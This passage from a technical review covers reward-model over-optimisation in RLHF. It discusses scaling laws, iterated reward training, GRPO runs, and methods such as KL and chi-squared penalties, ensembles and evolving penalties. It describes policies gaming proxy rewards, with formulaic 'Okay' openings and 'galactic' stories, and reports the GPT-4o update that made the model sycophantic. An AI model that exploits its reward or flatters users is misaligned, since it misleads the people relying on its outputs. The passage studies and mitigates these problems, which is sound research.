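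The KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so collecting ten times as many adds only 2.3 nats.

Aouad and colleagues warn of over-optimisation when the budget grows faster than this rate, but their proof includes no mechanism that would cause it. In the proof, each response's proxy score is its expected quality given all the labels. With this ideal proxy, a policy's expected proxy reward always equals its expected gold reward, so extra optimisation can stop helping but can't do harm. The harm occurs because a trained network's scores differ from those of the ideal proxy.

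### Testing the data law

The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. A 4-billion-parameter chat model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 pairs per prompt. Aouad and colleagues varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and tested each proxy on 128 other prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. They fitted the highest average gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached at any tested $n$ as a constant plus a multiple of a function of $M$, and tried various functions.

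They also tested reweighting, which gives each of the 8,192 responses a weight proportional to the exponential of its proxy score. This approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in peak gold reward that each function explains. Noisy labels come from sampling the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed about a third of the labels.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
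|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | exact | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but they provide much weaker evidence for choosing between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fits about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, and slightly better when the labels are noisy. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, statistical tests favour $\sqrt{\log M}$. The two functions are hard to separate because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a plot of $\sqrt{\log M}$ against $\log M$ is almost a straight line, departing from one by at most about 4% of its total rise. The fits also include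 an added constant that isn't in the theory, which makes them more flexible still.

The number of comparisons also rose with the number of prompts. Each prompt contributed 300 pairs, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand. The curve may therefore mostly reflect the value of new prompts, and collecting more labels for the same prompts could have a different effect.

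These experiments did not train a policy. Both methods chose among responses the starting model had already written, and the largest best-of-n sample corresponds to only 8 nats. Reinforcement learning can go much further, until the policy often writes responses that would hardly ever appear in such a pool. The law is well supported as a description of diminishing returns from data when selecting among existing responses, but its use for setting the KL budget of a training run is untested.

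### Repeated rounds of reward-model training

Many developers collect new preferences on the improved policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning law to predict the effect. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, and the coefficients stay the same, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

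This adds $b\,d\log k$ compared with one round over the same distance. Taken literally, the formula also makes the highest achievable gain $k$ times as large, but the gain can't keep growing with $k$ indefinitely. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became too short.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxies 70 or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. In each round, they collected gold labels for pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. Most results cover eight random seeds.

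In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, the gold reward of policies restarted from the original model each time stayed above zero even at high divergences. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, but most of the improvement came in the first three. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best.

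That reward model had four times as much data by the last round, which explains part of the improvement. But using only the newest labels, with the amount of data held constant, also prevented the collapse. Labels on the current policy's responses seem to be more useful than the same number of labels on the original policy's responses, probably because they cover the text that the earlier proxy scored wrongly.

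Continuing from the previous round's policy worked much worse than restarting. The continued policies over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, with average gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round from a point partway between the previous round's starting policy and its trained policy gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most still did not recover.

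The formula assumes that each round is short and continues from the last. Wolf and colleagues ran every round for the same 6,000 steps, long enough to go past the peak, so their result isn't clear evidence against the formula. It does show that new labels can't reliably repair a policy that has already collapsed. Continuing from the last round might still be worthwhile if each round stops before the peak.

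They also compared the distributions of proxy and gold rewards, after putting them on a common scale. The distributions became more alike as the policy's responses came to resemble those in the reward model's training data. At higher KL divergences they moved apart again in every round, fastest in the first. The average proxy and gold rewards can therefore be close even as the two rewards increasingly differ on individual responses.

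### Measurements under GRPO

No comparable law seems to exist for GRPO with a learned reward model. The closest design is in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which trains policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its gold models are an 8-billion-parameter reward model and GPT-4.1 Nano. Every 50 steps, it records the KL divergence, the gold-model win rate, and how often the proxy and gold models agree on pairs of new responses from the current policy. Agreement on new responses is more useful than accuracy on a fixed test set, which can't show that the policy has moved to text the proxy scores inaccurately.

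The paper's settings also show that a KL coefficient can transfer poorly between set-ups. In a search over the same six values, the selected coefficient was 0.01 for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and 0.1 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, although both used the same gold model.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same rise and fall in gold score with rubric rewards, which come from checking a response against written criteria rather than from a trained scalar reward model. On medical questions unlike those used in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while the proxy score kept rising, eventually to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The pattern therefore isn't limited to Bradley–Terry scores, though these runs can't show how a particular normalisation affects it.

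Quality can fall under GRPO because training is unstable rather than because of over-optimisation. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), a study of flattery, a basic GRPO run gained reward at first and then collapsed, with rising KL divergence and extremely short responses. The reward being optimised fell as well, so the policy wasn't exploiting it successfully. A minimum response length stabilised training. The GRPO runs in the tests of PAR also lost proxy reward and win rate together. The two problems have different remedies, so researchers need to track both proxy reward and quality to tell them apart.

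### The GPT-4o update

Companies rarely publish such measurements for released models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented case, the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering. A reward based on users' ratings was one of several changes in the update, along with others involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

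OpenAI calls this an early assessment and is less definite than Lambert about the role of the ratings. Lambert also says they came through a reward model, whereas OpenAI doesn't say how it turned them into a reward. OpenAI adds that memory sometimes made the flattery worse.

Adding a second reward can weaken the first even if the first reward's coefficient stays the same. Suppose a developer adds an uncorrelated reward with the same standard deviation as the first, then divides the total by its standard deviation. The first reward's contribution to each response weight falls by 29%, because the total's standard deviation is $\sqrt 2$ times the first reward's. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether its training normalises rewards in this way.

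The case doesn't show the rise and fall that the experiments measured. OpenAI published no scores for successive checkpoints, no KL divergences, and no runs with one change removed. Adding a reward also changes the objective, so training may have favoured flattery from the first step. If so, stopping earlier would have reduced the problem without producing a better model than the old one.

The account is more informative about how a developer can miss such a failure. OpenAI released the update although some expert testers had doubts, mainly because the users in its trial liked the model. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The trial's measures included the same kind of feedback, in the form of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users rate flattery highly at first, flattery raises both the reward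 and the trial result, so comparing the two reveals no gap.

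## Ways to limit over-optimisation

Reshaped scores such as PAR mainly keep a policy from getting worse late in training. Developers can also keep the policy close to its starting point, lower the reward where the reward model's predictions are uncertain, train a reward model that is harder to exploit, or change the reward during training. They must choose how strongly to apply each remedy, and they can't use the proxy reward to find the right setting because it can keep rising after quality has started to fall.

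### KL penalties and early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. They trained with several penalty coefficients and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A larger coefficient made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, much as stopping training early would. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. Because this widened the gap between the two, they left the penalty out of their other experiments.

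"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that an explicit KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward model's score at a given KL divergence from the initial policy, but warns that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update moves from a recent policy, which slows the growth of the KL divergence even without an explicit penalty. In the paper's experiments, this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, for unknown reasons.

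If a penalty works only like early stopping, choosing its coefficient amounts to choosing where to stop. Their laws for the gold reward show how much a wrong choice costs. Let $x$ be the distance $d$ at which training stops, divided by the distance at the peak. Dividing each law by its peak value removes both coefficients, and the share of the best possible gain that remains is

$$x\,(1-\log x)\ \text{for reinforcement learning}, \qquad x\,(2-x)\ \text{for best-of-}n.$$

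| KL divergence at the stop, relative to the peak | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 85% | 75% |
| Half | 95% | 91% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |

In reinforcement learning, missing the peak by a factor of two reduces the gain by less than a tenth. Larger errors lose much more of the gain when training goes past the peak than when it stops short, so stopping early is safer when the peak is uncertain. The 85% estimate for stopping early may be too high, because the reinforcement-learning law overstates gains very close to the starting policy.

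Early stopping needs one training run and a quality check at each checkpoint, while a search over penalty coefficients usually needs one run per coefficient. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) describes a cheaper search. If $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for coefficient $\beta$, then the optimal policy for coefficient $\beta/\lambda$ is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\lambda r/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\lambda}\,(\pi^*)^{\lambda}.$$

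A developer can therefore imitate a penalty twice as strong by mixing the two models' predictions with $\lambda = 0.5$. The method mixes them token by token during generation, which only approximates the formula for whole responses. It also assumes training has come close to the optimum.

In a toy summarisation task, the reward depended only on whether the summary's length fell within a set range. The reward rose with $\lambda$ both for mixed models and for models retrained at each strength. A policy could have earned this reward by copying the input and cutting it off at an allowed length, so the best strength could not have been identified from the reward. The paper recommends choosing the strength with automated evaluators or human ratings.

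### Penalising a different divergence

The KL divergence barely registers rare responses. In the heavy-tailed example from Kwa and colleagues, raising the probability of enormous errors from one in a billion to 1% costs only 0.15 nats. The chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\Big)^2,$$

squares the change in probability ratio, and for the same policy it is about 100,000.

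Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a theoretical reason to penalise this quantity. Rescale score $s$ and quality $g$ so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and let $\rho > 0$ be their correlation. The score is then $\rho g + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,e$, where the error $e$ has variance 1 and no correlation with quality. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of $e$ above $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

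$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[s] - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Quality must improve whenever the gain in score exceeds the square-root term. A KL penalty gives no such guarantee when errors are heavy-tailed.

A penalty of $\beta/2$ times the chi-squared divergence also changes the form of the optimal policy. As long as no factor is negative, the policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $1 + (r-\bar r)/\beta$, where $r$ is the response's score and $\bar r$ is the reference policy's average score. This is close to the KL solution for small score gaps but grows linearly instead of exponentially for large ones. If 1% of the reference policy's responses have a flaw and score 8 while the rest score 0, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ produces the flaw 9% of the time under the chi-squared penalty and 97% of the time under a KL penalty. The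 coefficient still matters, because at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy under the chi-squared penalty produces the flaw 80% of the time.

Laidlaw and colleagues report that the chi-squared penalty limited over-optimisation better than KL in four settings, including RLHF. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) applies the same idea to sampling, with a form of rejection sampling whose guarantee, unlike that of best-of-n, does not weaken as the number of samples grows. Both results are consistent with the finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping, because that experiment tested only KL.

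### Ensembles of reward models

A single score gives no indication of its own reliability. Reward models trained from different random seeds tend to agree on familiar text and disagree elsewhere, so a developer can lower the reward where they disagree. The two usual rules take the lowest score or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean:

$$\min_i r_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad \bar r - c\,\mathrm{Var}_i(r_i).$$

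Suppose three reward models score the responses in group A. Two of them give 4, 2, 1 and 1, but the other rewards a flaw in the third response and scores it 10 instead of 1. The average scores are 4, 2, 4 and 1, so the flawed response ties for first place. The minimum scores are 4, 2, 1 and 1, which removes the error. With $c = 0.1$, the second rule gives the flawed response $4 - 0.1 \times 18 = 2.2$, because its three scores have a variance of 18.

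These rules work only if the models' scores share the same additive constant. Subtracting each model's group mean doesn't fully solve this in a small group, because the spurious 10 also shifts the mean of the model that gave it. The minimums of the centred scores are −0.25, −2.25, −1 and −3.25, which ranks the flawed response second. Subtracting each model's score for the same reference response avoids the problem. Taking the minimum also allows a single model that underrates a good response to give it a low combined score.

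Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested both rules using a gold reward model, under clean labels and 25% label noise. For best-of-n, the rules almost eliminated over-optimisation and improved the gold reward by up to 70%. For PPO, they reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty, which did not lower performance.

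Taking the minimum score from an ensemble still fails when every member overrates the same flaw. If five models each had an independent 20% chance of overrating a flaw, all five would do so only 0.03% of the time. But if the preference data favour the flaw, the models will probably all learn to overrate it, and the minimum will be high too. *Helping or Herding?* found that ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but policies still exploited errors that all members shared. Separate pretraining takes a lot of compute, and every extra member adds memory and scoring time.

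### Making one reward model sturdier

An approach that needs less compute is to change how a single reward model learns. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), Yang, Ding and colleagues keep the language model's original output layer alongside the new scoring layer. They train the scoring layer on preferences and the original layer on a text-generation loss. Both layers use the same hidden states, so the network has to learn preferences without losing its general knowledge of language. The researchers report better accuracy on unfamiliar data and less over-optimisation.

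Hong and colleagues add a penalty on the average score in each training batch. For a batch of $B$ pairs, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\bigg(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[r(x_i,y_{i,w})+r(x_i,y_{i,l})\big]\bigg)^{2}.$$

Differentiating the formula shows that the extra term has the same gradient with respect to every score, proportional to the batch average, so a pair with scores of 10 and −10 adds no penalty. The paper instead describes the term as a restraint on extreme scores, with a gradient proportional to each response's own score. Averaged over random batches, the term penalises the overall mean and the differences between the average scores of pairs. It therefore acts mainly on the constants that the pairwise loss does not determine, and any restraint on the gap between the winner's and loser's scores must be indirect.

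Hong and colleagues tested whether regularised and plain Bradley–Terry reward models ranked responses in the same order as ArmoRM, an existing reward model they used as the gold model. On new prompts, the plain model's rank correlation with ArmoRM fell from 0.705 to 0.587 when the responses came from language models absent from its training data. The regularised models agreed best with ArmoRM for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar prompts and response sources.

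They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with RLOO. The gold reward levelled off halfway through with the plain reward model but kept rising with the regularised one. Because the gold reward did not clearly decline in the plain run, this comparison provides little evidence about severe over-optimisation.

A larger experiment used 8-billion-parameter reward models and RM-Bench, a test that varies both the content and the style of answers. The worse answer has the more elaborate style in hard pairs, and the better answer does in easy pairs. As the penalty's weight rose from 0 to 0.01, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on hard pairs but fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy pairs. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. The regularised model apparently relied less on style, even in pairs where the more elaborate answer was better.

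RLOO training with an intermediate weight of 0.001 produced responses averaging 1,337 characters, compared with 2,180 for the plain reward model. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.41% to 9.02%, which Hong and colleagues report as a relative increase of 7%. The absolute difference of 0.6 percentage points is within the sampling error of a test with 805 questions, so the reduction in length is the clearer result.

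Centring penalties don't help every reward model. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for text and images, tested a similar penalty on the sum of each pair's scores, with weights up to 0.1, and left it out of the default training recipe. Dividing the score by the logarithm of the response's length did not improve results either.

A developer can also target a known weakness in the reward model. *reWordBench* (2025) trains a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text. The model then lost less accuracy on altered inputs, even when the alterations were very different from paraphrasing. When it was used for alignment, a language-model judge preferred the resulting outputs to those produced using a standard reward model. Robustness did not improve on safety questions, presumably because the training data contained no explicit safety examples.

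All these reward models stay fixed while the policy trains. They have fewer errors for the policy to exploit, but nothing corrects the errors it finds.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep the reward model fixed and add corrections as the policy finds its errors. Their method, Dynalize, works as follows:

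1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 32 prompts, and the reward model scores them.
2. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the responses and their scores. It looks for bad habits in the responses that scored above their group's average.
3. If it finds the same habit in at least two groups, it writes a description that a judge can check on a single response. A second pass rejects descriptions that repeat an existing penalty, and each round adds at most one.
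4. A smaller language model checks every new response against the active penalties. The program subtracts 0.5 from the response's score for each penalty that applies.
5. The program removes a penalty once no sampled response triggers it.

Training uses a variant of GRPO that centres the rewards without dividing by the standard deviation. A single penalty therefore matters most when the rewards are nearly tied. If the best response in group B (2.04, 2.02, 2.01 and 2.01) is penalised, its weight falls from 0.02 to about −0.36. In group A, the same penalty lowers the best response's weight only from 2 to about 1.6. A penalty shared by the whole group cancels out, so a habit has to be penalised before it appears in every response.

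Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy on two tasks, clinical counselling and creative writing. For counselling, the reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences, and the policy was tested on MindEval, where conversations with a simulated patient are scored from 1 to 6. For creative writing, the reward model was trained on human preferences between stories, and the policy was tested on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which is scored from 0 to 100.

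| Reward | MindEval, best checkpoint | MindEval, steps 150–200 | EQ-Bench, best checkpoint | EQ-Bench, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward-model score kept rising while both test scores fell. About 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With penalties, the test scores fell much less and the best checkpoint was better. By these tests, early stopping without penalties would therefore not have matched the result.

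The tests are only partly independent of the reward, because GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, simulated the patients and judged both tasks. Two other language models re-rated the counselling conversations and also rated the penalised run higher, by 0.46 and 0.64 points late in training, compared with 0.45 for GLM 5.2. Baldo and colleagues report no such check for the stories, and no human ratings for either task. The counselling comparison also uses just one run with penalties and one without.

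The penalties overlap with the test criteria even when the judge is changed. One of MindEval's five scales gives lower scores for repeated phrases and formulaic replies, which many of the penalties also target. Late in training, the penalised policy led by 1.14 points on that scale and by 0.19 to 0.35 on the others. Compared with the best checkpoint trained on the reward model alone, its average lead on the other four scales was only 0.10.

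The penalties can also introduce new errors. Despite the check for duplicates, four of the 20 counselling penalties are for explaining how or why an exercise works. A reply could therefore lose several half-points for one such explanation, even if the patient would have found it useful. A policy trained this way learns GLM 5.2's criteria for good counselling as well as the psychologists'.

Baldo and colleagues also tested whether they could use the discovered habits to repair the reward model. They paired high-scoring responses that triggered no penalties with responses that triggered at least one, and added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000 examples. Accuracy on the reward model's test set hardly changed (78.5% before, 78.6% after). In a new training run, the score rose and quality fell as before, but most of the habits were different.

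This seems to conflict with the iterated training by Wolf and colleagues, in which new labels reduced over-optimisation, but the two methods differed. Wolf and colleagues collected gold labels in every round, and they got the best results by restarting the policy. Baldo and colleagues retrained only once, with labels derived from the old reward model and the penalties. Repeated labelling can catch the new errors that appear after a single repair has removed the known ones.

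### Updating the reward model at every step

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates part of the reward model after every policy update. R2M samples a group of responses from the policy and saves the policy's hidden states for them. The reward model reads each response as usual. A small attention module then extracts information from the saved hidden states and mixes it into the vector that determines the score. The reward model's own vector dominates at first, and the policy's information gains weight as training continues.

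After the policy update, the program pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group and labels the higher-scoring one the winner. It trains the attention module and final scoring layer on these pairs and leaves the rest of the reward model unchanged to save computation.

This loop adds no new human or AI judgement. If the reward model scores a flawed response highest, that response becomes the winner, and the update tends to raise its score further. The reward model can adapt to new kinds of text, but its own labels can't show that a ranking is wrong.

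R2M also adds a loss meant to separate responses with nearly equal scores. To compute it, R2M standardises the group's scores, applies a softmax and takes the entropy of the result, which training then minimises. But standardising removes the overall size of the gaps, so groups A and B have the same entropy. The loss favours groups in which one response stands out and the others tie.

Despite these problems, the final policies did well. These are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 22.9% before reinforcement learning:

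| Reward model | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 29.5% |
| Only the scoring layer updated | 31.0% | 32.0% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 35.6% |

Replacing the policy's hidden states with random noise lowered the RLOO result to 25.4%, so those states apparently contain useful information. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs from 72.3% to 78.6%. On TL;DR summaries, R2M with RLOO raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%.

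The AlpacaEval judge isn't used in training, so it is a better test than the reward. But GPT-4 models supplied both the AlpacaEval judgements and the original UltraFeedback ratings, so the win rates and the accuracy figure could reflect the same preferences. Huang and colleagues also don't show how an independent measure of quality changed as the KL divergence grew. The results support the claim that R2M produces a better final policy, but they don't establish that it delays over-optimisation.

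Policies trained with R2M moved further from the reference policy and earned higher rewards. Those rewards are weak evidence, because a reward model that trains on its own rankings can widen its score gaps without becoming more accurate. Huang and colleagues also prove a smaller upper bound on the reward model's error, but this doesn't guarantee that the error itself is smaller.

### What to track during training

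A developer needs at least one measure of quality that was not used in the reward, its training labels or any added penalties. A different language model can judge responses regularly, with human ratings as an occasional check. The human ratings also need to differ from the training signal. In OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o, they differed only partly.

Small declines are hard to detect. If a judge compares two checkpoints on $n$ prompts, the standard error of the win rate is about $0.5/\sqrt n$. It takes about 1,100 prompts for a true win rate of 53% to be two standard errors above an even split. Choosing the highest-scoring of many checkpoints also tends to overstate its win rate, because the choice favours scores that are high by chance. With ten equally good checkpoints, 805 prompts each and independent errors, the highest score would on average be 2.7 percentage points too high.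 The developer should therefore test the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts.

Comparing this measure with the proxy reward helps to distinguish over-optimisation from other problems:

| Proxy reward | Independent quality measure | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Useful training | Continue |
| Rises | Levels off | The reward model no longer separates better from worse responses | Collect labels on current responses |
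| Rises | Falls | Over-optimisation | Return to an earlier checkpoint and change the reward or its limits |
| Falls | Falls | Unstable training | Check the learning rate, clipping and response lengths |

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved and helps to locate the peak in repeated runs of the same set-up. A threshold from another model or algorithm may not apply. Because KL divergence is an average, it can hide rare but extreme changes, as with the heavy-tailed policy that moved only 0.0003 nats, so the largest log-ratios of individual responses are also worth recording.

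Response length is easy to measure and often changes when a policy exploits its reward. Over-optimised policies often produce longer answers, but some unstable GRPO runs collapse into very short ones. Counting common openings and repeated words would have exposed "Okay" and "galactic" early. A sudden change in any of these measures is a reason to read a sample of responses, especially the highest-scoring ones.

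Developers can measure the spread of raw scores within each group before normalisation to see what the response weights depend on. It is useful to track the share of groups whose spread is smaller than the score gap needed for the reward model to agree reliably with annotators. A rise in that share matters most under GRPO's standard-deviation normalisation, which magnifies small score differences. If the spread suddenly grows because one response far outscores the rest, developers should check that response for a flaw before training makes the flaw common.
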